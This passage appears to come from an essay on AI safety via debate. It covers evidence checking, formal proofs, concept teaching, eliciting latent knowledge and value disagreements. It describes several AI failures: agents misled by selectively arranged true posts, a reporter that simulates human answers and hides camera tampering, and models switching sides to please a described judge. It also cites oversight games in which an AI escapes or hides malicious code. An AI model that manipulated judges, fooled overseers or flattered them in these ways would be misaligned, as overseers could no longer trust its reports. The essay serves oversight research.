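A simulation could have helped in the programming debate that Gould and colleagues describe, where the program's answer was 6, the critic's was 4 and the right one was 5. If the critic had simulated the random walk 10,000 times, the average would almost certainly have fallen between 4.9 and 5.1, which would have ruled out both wrong answers. The judge would then have needed only to confirm that the simulation followed the problem's rules.

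Published sources are harder to use than a short story. In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources to cite. Debate's gain of about seven points was much smaller than the 28 points with hidden stories, but these judges already had opinions about the claims. Both the debaters and the consultants had sources, so comparing them can't show how much the sources helped.

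A story is also a single text that contains nearly everything relevant to the question. The scientific literature contains thousands of papers, some of them wrong, and an accurate quotation from a bad study passes the same check as one from a good study. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their method would work with so much evidence. They also point out that a model may have learned things it can't trace to any source.

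Even a perfect check helps only if its result affects the verdict. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions to trust only verified ones. Designers could prevent this by deleting unverified quotations before the judge sees them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a stricter protocol, with a single AI, in which whether a person accepts a claim depends only on the checks it has passed. Each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim, but someone still has to show that this limit holds, including for claims an AI has chosen because they are likely to pass.

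### True evidence that misleads

In one story that Parrish and colleagues used, an alien ship has captured some people. The right answer to a question about the ship's main concern is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically demand that captives arrive unharmed.

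The quotation is genuine in both cases, so checking it doesn't help. The best reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can show that something is missing. A search of the whole story could show that the words never appear, though the judge would still have to decide whether the story hints at bounty hunters in other words. In the QuALITY experiments, the answer key settles such disputes. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, but in a real debate there may be no such writer.

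A debater can also mislead by choosing and arranging true statements. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, built a system to do this. One AI model gathers true statements that point towards a rumour, a second arranges them into a series of social media posts, and a third checks them against the original records. The posts never present the rumour itself as fact.

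The researchers tried this with 1,090 rumours about six news events and showed the posts to 14 language models. Twelve accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts mentioned a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, early in an account of the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and later reported his death. A model concluded that he had been the first victim, though the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. Hu and colleagues counted this as an error, whether or not the rumour was true, because the posts didn't support the conclusion.

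Having another model review the same posts, along with five models' reports on them, didn't help much. The reviewing model still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours, depending on the models involved. All the reports were based on the same selection of posts, so their agreement added no new evidence.

The models' reactions to removing posts also didn't show which conclusions had support. Removing the most influential post changed a model's conclusion more often than removing a random one (15.5% vs. 4.8%). But in artificial examples where the researchers knew all the facts, posts that proved a claim and posts that only hinted at one had similar patterns of influence.

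Hu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. It flagged 91.1% of the misleading series and only 4.4% of ordinary series about the same events. Giving models the monitor's assessment made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. But the test is strict, since only 38.8% of the similar series that the researchers built around claims that weren't rumours contained a post that directly established the claim. The monitor also doesn't combine several posts into one chain of reasoning, as many sound arguments do.

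None of these models received arguments from an opponent. In a debate about the *Charlie Hebdo* rumour, Bob could point out that the posts don't give the order of the deaths, or quote a report that does. This gives the judge an advantage over a reviewer who sees only what Alice selected. But Bob needs access to the full record, enough turns to correct the impression, and a reason to do so. He lacked a reason in the earlier bridge example, where Alice's choice of facts affected only the judge's opinion of the owner.

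More effort also made the selections more misleading. For the rumours about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, the full system succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single model with one prompt. A debater that trains against a judge would have many more chances to learn which true facts mislead.

### Formal proof as the limiting case

A formal proof leaves the judge less to decide than any other kind of evidence. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

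No judge had to assess those steps. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is right.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Independent programs accept the proof.

Computers did most of the work for the last three. The first needed people who understood both Lean and number theory. They had already examined the statement, because it was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

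Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, shows how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

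A paper's code may not state the same theorem as the paper. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and a Xena post reports that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. Some statements are also very long. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for its exceptional cases.

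Debate could help here because Bob can refute the faulty version of Fermat's theorem by naming four numbers that a judge can check in seconds. In a long list of definitions, he could point to a single wrong one, as in cross-examination, but the judge would still need to know the intended definition.

The checking program also has to be correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a bug that made Lean display a nonsensical short proof of the theorem as correct. When asked for a small piece of text from an impossibly distant position, one part of Lean returned an empty result and another returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, so AI systems can help find weaknesses in a proof checker as well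 as in a judge.

The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. Listing the assumptions behind the false proof would have revealed an extra one, which amounts to trusting Lean's compiler. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the same test on Alpöge's proof found only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted that proof. Programmers can find and repair a flaw in a proof checker, as Lean's developers did within five days, but not a flaw in a human judge.

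Few questions allow a proof of this kind. To state "this bridge is safe" formally, someone must first decide which loads, materials and kinds of failure to include, and people can dispute all those choices. An engineer can prove that a model of the bridge withstands a certain load, but only inspections and measurements can show that the model matches the bridge.

Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. By November 22, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with the help of AI models, that aimed to explain the argument for the Riemann hypothesis in ordinary mathematical language. The draft still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove, though the whole proof had already passed a computer check.

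## Whether debate can convey what the judge cannot understand

A human judge has to understand at least the disputed part of an argument to rule on it, whereas a computer can certify a proof that nobody understands. How debate can help a judge who doesn't understand depends on what the judge lacks. This may be a fact, the time to check a long argument, or a concept that someone could teach. Or the AI may have no reasons to give, because it has learned a pattern from data and can't break it down into steps.

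One medical question can illustrate all four. Neural networks can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025). Suppose an ophthalmologist judges a debate about one such photograph. Alice says the patient is a woman, and Bob says the patient is a man.

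If the judge lacks only a fact, Alice can supply it by quoting the patient's medical record. The experiments with hidden stories tested this kind of ignorance. *AI safety via debate* had suggested hiding information from the judge because few AI systems in 2018 could outthink people, so experimenters would have to replace "thinks better" with "knows more". The debaters also need some way to reveal the fact, because debating whether a coin landed heads isn't useful if the coin stays hidden.

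Now suppose the judge lacks time. Alice has an archive of 80,000 photographs and argues that women's retinas are slightly darker on average, and that this one is darker too. A judge who measured one photograph a minute would need about eight months of full-time work to check her average. Because Bob can measure the photographs himself, the halving strategy narrows the dispute to a single photograph in 17 rounds. The lower bound for protocols that treat human judgment as a black box shows that some other long arguments have no such shortcut.

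### How far one line of argument can reach

The hope that debate can work on questions far beyond the judge's ability depends on reducing what the judge must evaluate. In the comparison with Go, even a beginner who can't tell good moves from bad can count the score when the game ends.

The judge may not need to know what the words mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others, all about "functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either term can still see that the statement follows, and rules against Alice. She can't dispute one of the three premises instead, because she claimed to have found the *first* mistake.

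They expect this example to leave readers uneasy. People may be bad at checking statements full of unfamiliar words, and a debater might slip in a flaw that its opponent misses. A judge might also be able to follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100. That is enough in theory, but judging this way is unnatural and may lead to more mistakes.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well oversight holds up as the overseen system pulls ahead. They rated language models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. A model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Each model also received two ratings in each of four oversight games, one as the overseer and one as the system trying to defeat oversight.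 If these ratings are *G* and *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

In the debate game, the debaters argued for three rounds and a judge picked the winner. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, while on a fourth, capability made little difference in either role. These results are encouraging, and they make sense if the honest debater improves along with the dishonest one.

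Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a chain of oversight would work. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates:

| Oversight game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
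| Finding hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games comes mostly from its higher chance baseline. A judge who guesses is right in half of all debates, whereas random players almost never win the other games. Debate's score is only 1.7 points better than guessing, and it falls towards 50% as the gap grows.

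The researchers made these estimates by extending straight lines fitted to existing models, which they prompted but didn't train to deceive. The estimates also concern a gap in general ability, and the questions came from ordinary tests, so the results provide little evidence about a judge who lacks a concept that the argument needs.

### Teaching the judge a concept

Suppose that men's and women's retinas differ in some combination of colours that ophthalmologists have no name for. Alice could define it, show the judge examples and let the judge measure it in the disputed photograph. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) does something similar outside debate. It reports that even heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a network, hadn't revealed how networks recognise a patient's sex, and instead builds an index that people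 can calculate from measured colours. Alice could use such an index in a debate, but her argument would leave out anything else the network picks up.

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from a superhuman system comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

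AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers compared the line of play it chose with lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a second list of numbers, *v*, such that

*v* · *z*(chosen, *t*) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected, *t*) for every move *t*.

The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the inequality means that AlphaZero's plan shows more of the concept than the alternatives do. Among the lists that satisfied the inequality, the researchers looked for one with few large entries, to leave out irrelevant information. They then kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system play similar positions and it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

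In one example, White's queen and rook are well placed to attack Black's weakened king. Most players would keep attacking, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to defend, but it is the only way to keep the advantage.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions involving the same concepts. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* reports that their agreement with AlphaZero rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Teaching failed for one of the concepts. The study had four participants and used different positions before and after, so some of the gain could come from easier positions or from learning to expect strange moves. But all four improved, and their comments suggested that they understood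 the plans.

The experiment didn't use debate. The grandmasters had one teacher and good reason to trust it, because it plays better than they do. A judge in a debate may have two teachers, one of whom, Alice, is teaching a false concept with carefully chosen examples. Bob can answer with counterexamples, but the judge must recognize that they count against Alice.

Debaters also normally argue in words, and Schut and colleagues found it hard to name these concepts without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters learned from examples and relied on a lifetime of chess. A debate about such a concept might need many examples and time for the judge to practise. Even then, an ordinary player might not learn what the grandmasters did.

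The experiment also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, since the researchers had discarded concepts that another AI couldn't learn from examples. Some of that knowledge is already familiar, as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human concepts can be read from the program's internal activity. But *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. It found that human concepts could be identified with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that drive the network's strong play.

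### When there are no steps to show

Suppose Alice's learned pattern identifies the patient's sex correctly 87% of the time, but she can't give the judge any reason to believe it. The judge's confidence stays at 50% whichever answer Alice defends, so she earns the same reward either way. Training gives her no incentive to say what the pattern indicates.

The problem is worse when the judge can follow a weaker argument. If a simple comparison of colours is right 60% of the time and the judge always rules for the answer it supports, Alice's best strategy is to give that answer even when her pattern indicates the opposite. Training would then reduce her accuracy from 87% to 60%. Bob may recognise the same pattern, but, like the critics of computer programs, he can help only if the judge can test what he says.

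AlphaZero's evaluation of a position is also a learned pattern that comes without an explanation, but two players can settle a dispute about it by playing on until someone wins. The lack of an explanation therefore isn't enough to cause this problem. Debaters who disagree about a photograph of an eye also have no comparable way to settle their dispute.

Irving and colleagues would prefer Alice to admit in such cases that she can't justify an answer, and they suggest rewarding her if she successfully argues that nobody could settle the question within the debate. This reward is hard to balance. If the argument always wins, debate is useless. Developers would notice that, but they might not notice when Alice confidently gives an answer she should have withheld and Bob can't show that she should have withheld it.

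### What a model knows and what a person would conclude

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this gap with an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a security camera will show after a series of actions, and another searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in these cases, the first part must in some sense represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't show it.

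Developers could train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The people asking understand the question, just as the ophthalmologist understands what it means for a patient to be a woman. But developers can train the reporter only on cases where people can work out the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" answers from the model's internal information about the diamond, while a "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when people would be fooled. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator does better because it reproduces those mistakes.

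Debate could help by teaching people about more ways to steal a diamond, so a reporter that simulated an unaided person would give some wrong answers in training. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate works as well as it could. Even then, a reporter could do perfectly in training by simulating the best-informed person that debate can produce. It would fail when a theft relied on something the model knew and even this person didn't.

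They think this could happen because "gradient descent is more efficient than science." Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. It keeps any change that improves the predictions, whereas people have to find changes to their beliefs that they can understand. A future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, might need far less computation to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Debate would then need much more computation than an opaque system with the same knowledge.

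A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, tries to skip the slow process of discovery. It searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and has them adopt it. But the picture that gives the best predictions may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict every pixel in the video and still not know whether the diamond was there.

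*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA*, a forum reply, points out that the report's only objection to debate is its cost. It argues that someone who wanted to protect a diamond would pay for enough computation, or have the debaters argue about each action instead of letting an opaque system choose. The report indeed doesn't show that debate is impossible here, but the reply accepts that cost could matter a great deal in a race between AI companies. And if debaters must justify every action, the system has to give up any plan whose merits they can't explain. Irving and colleagues were willing to accept a similar sacrifice, since answers that nobody can explain may be less trustworthy. They thought that waiting for systems that can explain themselves would preserve most of the benefits, if the delay was acceptable.

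### Debating how reliable a pattern is

The judge can also assess how often a pattern gives the right answer without understanding the pattern. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health database. The network correctly predicted sex in 86.5% of other Biobank photographs, but in only 78.6% of 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre. Its accuracy on the eye centre's photographs was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, the part of the retina used for sharp central vision.

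Suppose this network classifies the patient as a woman. Alice cites its 86.5% accuracy. Bob replies that the patient comes from an eye clinic, where accuracy is 78.6%, and then points out a diseased fovea, which lowers it to 69.4%. The judge can follow all of this and should end up about 69% confident that Alice is right, without knowing how the network predicts sex.

The debaters can also argue about which record is relevant. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but contains fewer cases. The figures imply that about 107 of the 252 photographs showed foveal disease, so the true accuracy for such eyes could easily be anywhere from 61% to 78%. Bob might also look for groups in which the network did badly by chance. Alice needs to know how many groupings he tried, because if he tries 20 independent ones that make no real difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one will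 look significant at the usual 5% level.

The model's track record has to come from outside the debate. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model defending opposite answers, they share the same track record, so the judge can't use it to decide whom to believe. Developers need predictions that the model made before it had a side to defend, and they need to know which of those predictions were right.

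Developers can't safely find out the answers to many important questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that they can't put a possibly dangerous AI in situations where it could do serious harm and count how often it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about the system's behaviour when the stakes are real.

A perfect record on the questions people can check may also be no evidence of accuracy on the rest. The two reporters in the diamond example would have identical records until a theft fooled everyone watching the video. Even then, the records would differ only if somebody looked inside the vault.

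## Questions of value, where no fact settles the verdict

People can agree on all the relevant facts and still disagree about what to do. Someone can open the vault to check whether the diamond is still there, but no such check can show whether a museum ought to search every visitor's bag to protect it.

Most practical questions mix facts with values. Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to install face-recognition cameras in a railway station. Debate might help a judge estimate how many assaults the cameras would prevent, which is a question of fact, while how much privacy travellers should give up to prevent an assault is a question of value. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that developers can't cleanly separate the two when they train a model on people's answers. For example, a rule that mentions gender works only if the system recognises gender, and several commercial systems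 with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time.

### What people would endorse after reflection

Irving and Askell define human values roughly as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and allowing for differences between groups. Reflection matters because a quick answer may come from ignorance or from a bias, such as favouring one's own group. Their target is therefore reflective equilibrium, the judgment a person would reach with full information and enough time to think.

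Nobody can put a person in that position, but debate might approximate it. A resident may support the cameras at first because she imagines only strangers on the recordings. Bob points out that they would also show whom she meets and when she visits a clinic. If this changes her mind, she is probably closer to the view she would reach after thinking it through. The debaters look for considerations she would eventually have found on her own.

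The best argument for this target is that nobody has a better one. Irving and Askell distinguish what people consider good from what may be objectively good, and point out that developers can't yet train AI on the latter. Anyone who says a judge's values are mistaken has to give reasons, and a judge who reflected fully would already have weighed them. People who condemn slavery today can explain what its defenders got wrong. Much of it was false belief and inconsistency, which reflection can correct.

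People may not have a consistent set of values underneath their errors. Irving and Askell accept this, but argue that debate can still work because a conversation can change the mind of someone who relies on intuition and emotion. The result depends heavily on the judge. A judge willing to drop a bias once someone reveals it could end up unbiased, while one who welcomes every statement that supports the bias could end up more biased. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition and add that the threshold may differ widely between questions.

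In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can't forever aim to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often in the here and now. If so, the resident's reflection on cameras may have no fixed endpoint. She might end up firmly for or against them depending on which arguments she hears first, and be content with her view either way.

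### When the judge's values are wrong

Others think that a person can reflect perfectly and still be wrong. Reflection starts from the values a person already has. It can remove false beliefs and contradictions, but someone who consistently gives no weight to the suffering of foreigners may still give it none afterwards.

Suppose this person judges a debate about dumping toxic waste across the border. Bob shows that the waste would poison thousands of people. Alice agrees, but replies that none of them live in this country. The judge rules for Alice, and would do the same after a century of thought. Both debaters told the truth and the judge understood everything, so better debaters wouldn't help. The proofs about debate take human judgment as given, so a perfect protocol would produce this same verdict.

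Evolution gives some reason to worry that everyone's values contain mistakes of this kind. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what AI developers should make of arguments that the evolutionary origins of our values cast doubt on them. These arguments start from the idea that evolution favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and have children. Loyalty to one's own group, for example, could have spread for that reason whether or not outsiders matter just as much. If all people share such a distortion, a longer debate or a larger jury may not correct it, because everyone involved reasons with faculties shaped by the same history.

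A defender of reflection can reply that this history is equally a reason to doubt the critic's own values. The critic also has no other training signal, so both sides would probably train AI in much the same way today. They disagree about what a successful debate establishes. For the defender, if people would still endorse a verdict after all possible reflection, there is nothing further to check. The critic thinks the verdict may still be an error that nobody can detect, which is a reason to avoid decisions that later generations couldn't reverse.

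### Doing what the overseer wants

Some researchers accept that an overseer's values may be wrong but still want AI to serve the overseer. They treat getting an AI system to try to do what a person wants as a separate problem from working out what is worth wanting. A good human assistant may object to a plan, or ask questions that help an employer see what they really want, but doesn't secretly carry out a different plan.

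This position is strongest when people can't inspect an AI system's values. A system that overrides its overseer's bad values and one that overrides good values would both claim to know better. People who can't tell which one they have are safer with a system they can correct, because they can then also correct their own mistakes later. On this view, the toxic waste verdict is a human failure that people have to fix by other means, and those who live across the border bear the harm until they do.

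The position also needs an overseer whose wishes are clear. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual description of alignment doesn't specify what or whose values are the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes replacing the overseer's preferences with standards that suit the system's social role and that all stakeholders have negotiated. For a system that advises on station cameras, the standard might be to report the likely effects on crime and privacy and leave the choice to the city council. A judge could then rule on whether the report met the standard, which is much closer to a question of fact. But if the stakeholders wanted the system to make recommendations, they would have to settle their original disagreement about how much privacy to give up to prevent an assault.

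### Two judges who agree on the facts

Suppose two careful judges, Ruth and Omar, hear the same debate about the station. Both accept that the cameras would prevent 40 assaults a year and would record the movements of everyone who passes through. Ruth thinks that preventing 20 assaults a year would justify this loss of privacy, while Omar would want at least 100, so Ruth rules for the cameras and Omar against them. Neither has made a factual mistake that a debater could point out.

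Suppose developers train one copy of a model with Ruth as the only judge and another with Omar, using many stations of the same size. If training works perfectly, the copies give the following advice.

| Assaults prevented per year | Trained with Ruth | Trained with Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No cameras | No cameras |
| 40 | Cameras | No cameras |
| 150 | Cameras | Cameras |

Two copies of the same model, trained with the same rules and facts but under judges with different thresholds, learn different policies. More training doesn't make the policies converge, because each copy only learns to follow its own judge's threshold more exactly.

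When judges disagree about values, training on a mix of them produces the majority's verdict rather than a compromise. If 60% of judges favour cameras at a disputed station and 40% oppose them, a debater who argues for cameras wins 60% of the time. Training then favours cameras at every disputed station, and the system's answer gives no sign that 40% of judges disagreed.

A jury can reduce factual error when its members tend to be right and make different mistakes, but Ruth and Omar's disagreement doesn't come from a mistake. With the same 60–40 split, a large random jury almost always votes for cameras. In a neighbouring city where only 40% of people think like Ruth, a jury of the same kind almost always votes against cameras. Each jury reliably finds out which view is more common in its city. Majority voting may still be a fair way to decide, but Condorcet's theorem doesn't show that it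 is.

Irving and Askell expect such disagreements to persist even at reflective equilibrium. They would still call an AI system aligned if it recognised the disagreement and either chose an action that is reasonable whoever is right or returned the question to people for further deliberation. In *AI safety via debate*, Alice can do this by arguing that two options are too dissimilar to compare. But Ruth has no trouble comparing privacy with safety, so she would probably rule against a debater who said it couldn't be done. Developers could instead ask the debaters to predict how a varied group of judges would split, and reward accurate predictions. The answer would then be a fact about people's values, but someone would still have to decide how to act on it.

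Irving and Askell also suggest inaction as a fallback. It isn't always available, since a driver whose brakes fail may have to swerve left or right. But they think a safe delay is usually possible in the long-term cases that concern them most, and that it leaves people no worse off than if they had no powerful AI. Delay can prevent a catastrophe, but it favors Omar over Ruth, because the station remains without cameras, as he wanted, while the city deliberates.

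### Clarified or manipulated

Debate can also change a judge's values. Suppose Omar's threshold falls from 100 assaults to 30 during the debate, so he rules for the cameras. Perhaps Alice reminded him that he had never objected to ticket gates that record every journey, and he couldn't explain why cameras were so much worse. Or perhaps she described one victim's injuries in such detail that he stopped thinking about privacy. The comparison with ticket gates seems to have clarified his values, while the description of the injuries looks more like manipulation.

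Alice earns the same reward in both cases, and checking her facts wouldn't tell them apart. Holland and colleagues note that the framing of true evidence can affect how a judge interprets it and may influence later decisions. Developers can easily measure whether an argument changed Omar's mind, but not whether it improved his values.

*AI safety via debate* suggests asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If each new statement is still changing the judge's mind at the end, the debate isn't working. This check would catch a judge who agrees with whoever spoke last, but it could miss a manipulated judge who settles on a view and keeps it.

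Experimenters could learn more by changing which side has the more skilled debater. Suppose judges like Omar end up with a threshold of 30 when the better debater supports cameras and 300 when the better debater opposes them. Their final views would depend more on the debaters' skill than on what the judges care about. Experimenters could also tell Omar how Alice chose her argument. He probably wouldn't mind that she had noticed an inconsistency in his views, but he might well change his verdict if he learned that she had tried 500 stories on people like him and picked the most upsetting. A few weeks later, experimenters could ask him about a related issue, such as police access to phone records, to see whether he applies the same principle.

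If Omar's new view survived all these tests, we could reasonably say that he endorsed it. If values can be mistaken, the tests couldn't show that his view was right. They might also miss manipulation so thorough that he approved of it afterwards.

Some questions of value are easier to study because most people agree on part of the answer. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical ones either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the name shouldn't have mattered. Researchers could therefore add a few steps of debate and see whether the gap shrinks or grows. One difficulty is that debate judges would know they were in an experiment, whereas the employers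 didn't. The test also works only for biases that most people already reject, so it couldn't settle the disagreement between Ruth and Omar.

### Experiments on questions of value

Very few debate experiments test questions of value, mainly because experimenters need to know the right answers to measure accuracy. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that someone could easily believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Since then, researchers have mostly used stories, mathematics, programs and scientific claims. Even the recent experiment with human judges by Carro and colleagues covered only scientific and technological developments.

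In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave up measuring accuracy so they could study subjective questions. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They dropped every question on which rephrasing changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates instead of humans.

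Before some of the debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief. The models often switched to the side this judge would prefer, but they rarely abandoned their beliefs when no judge was described. A model that behaves this way might recommend cameras to Ruth and argue against them to Omar, even before it had been trained on their verdicts. Having an opponent didn't reliably prevent the switching. Two of the models switched more often in consultancy, and the other two switched more often in debate.

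The actual judge had instructions to be objective and didn't play the role described to the debaters. All four models persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they already believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, since a debater arguing against its own belief is in one sense lying.

The evidence for that reading is weak, because the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs. For example, all the debaters put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge did too, they would win more often when defending the law even if they argued both sides equally well. The judge's verdicts fit this explanation, since it tended to pick the same side of a question whoever argued for it, with agreement of 78% in consultancy and about 85% in debate. The researchers also suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial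 role. When another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it often does in people.

When the debaters took turns, the judge also significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Researchers can check whether such a bias leads to wrong verdicts when a question has an answer key, but on a moral question they can't tell which speaking order gives the better answer.

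*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) compares the values in AI-generated and human debate texts. It measures how debaters express and organise appeals to values, not whether a judge's values improve. The paper warns in its ethics statement that people could misuse the method to target audiences with such appeals. Training might also teach a debater to do this.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute now treat disagreement about values as a separate problem from biased judgment. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues list "plural and contested values" as its own bottleneck in human supervision. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that values vary between people, cultures and contexts, and change over time. They ask what alignment should aim at given this variation, and how talking to AI changes people's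 values.

Much of the practical work still sets these questions aside. AISI's research agenda on human error includes moral blind spots among judges' mistakes, but assumes that every output has a quality that people could in theory know. That assumption fits a computer program or a medical diagnosis, but it fits advice about station cameras only after someone has chosen between Ruth's threshold and Omar's.
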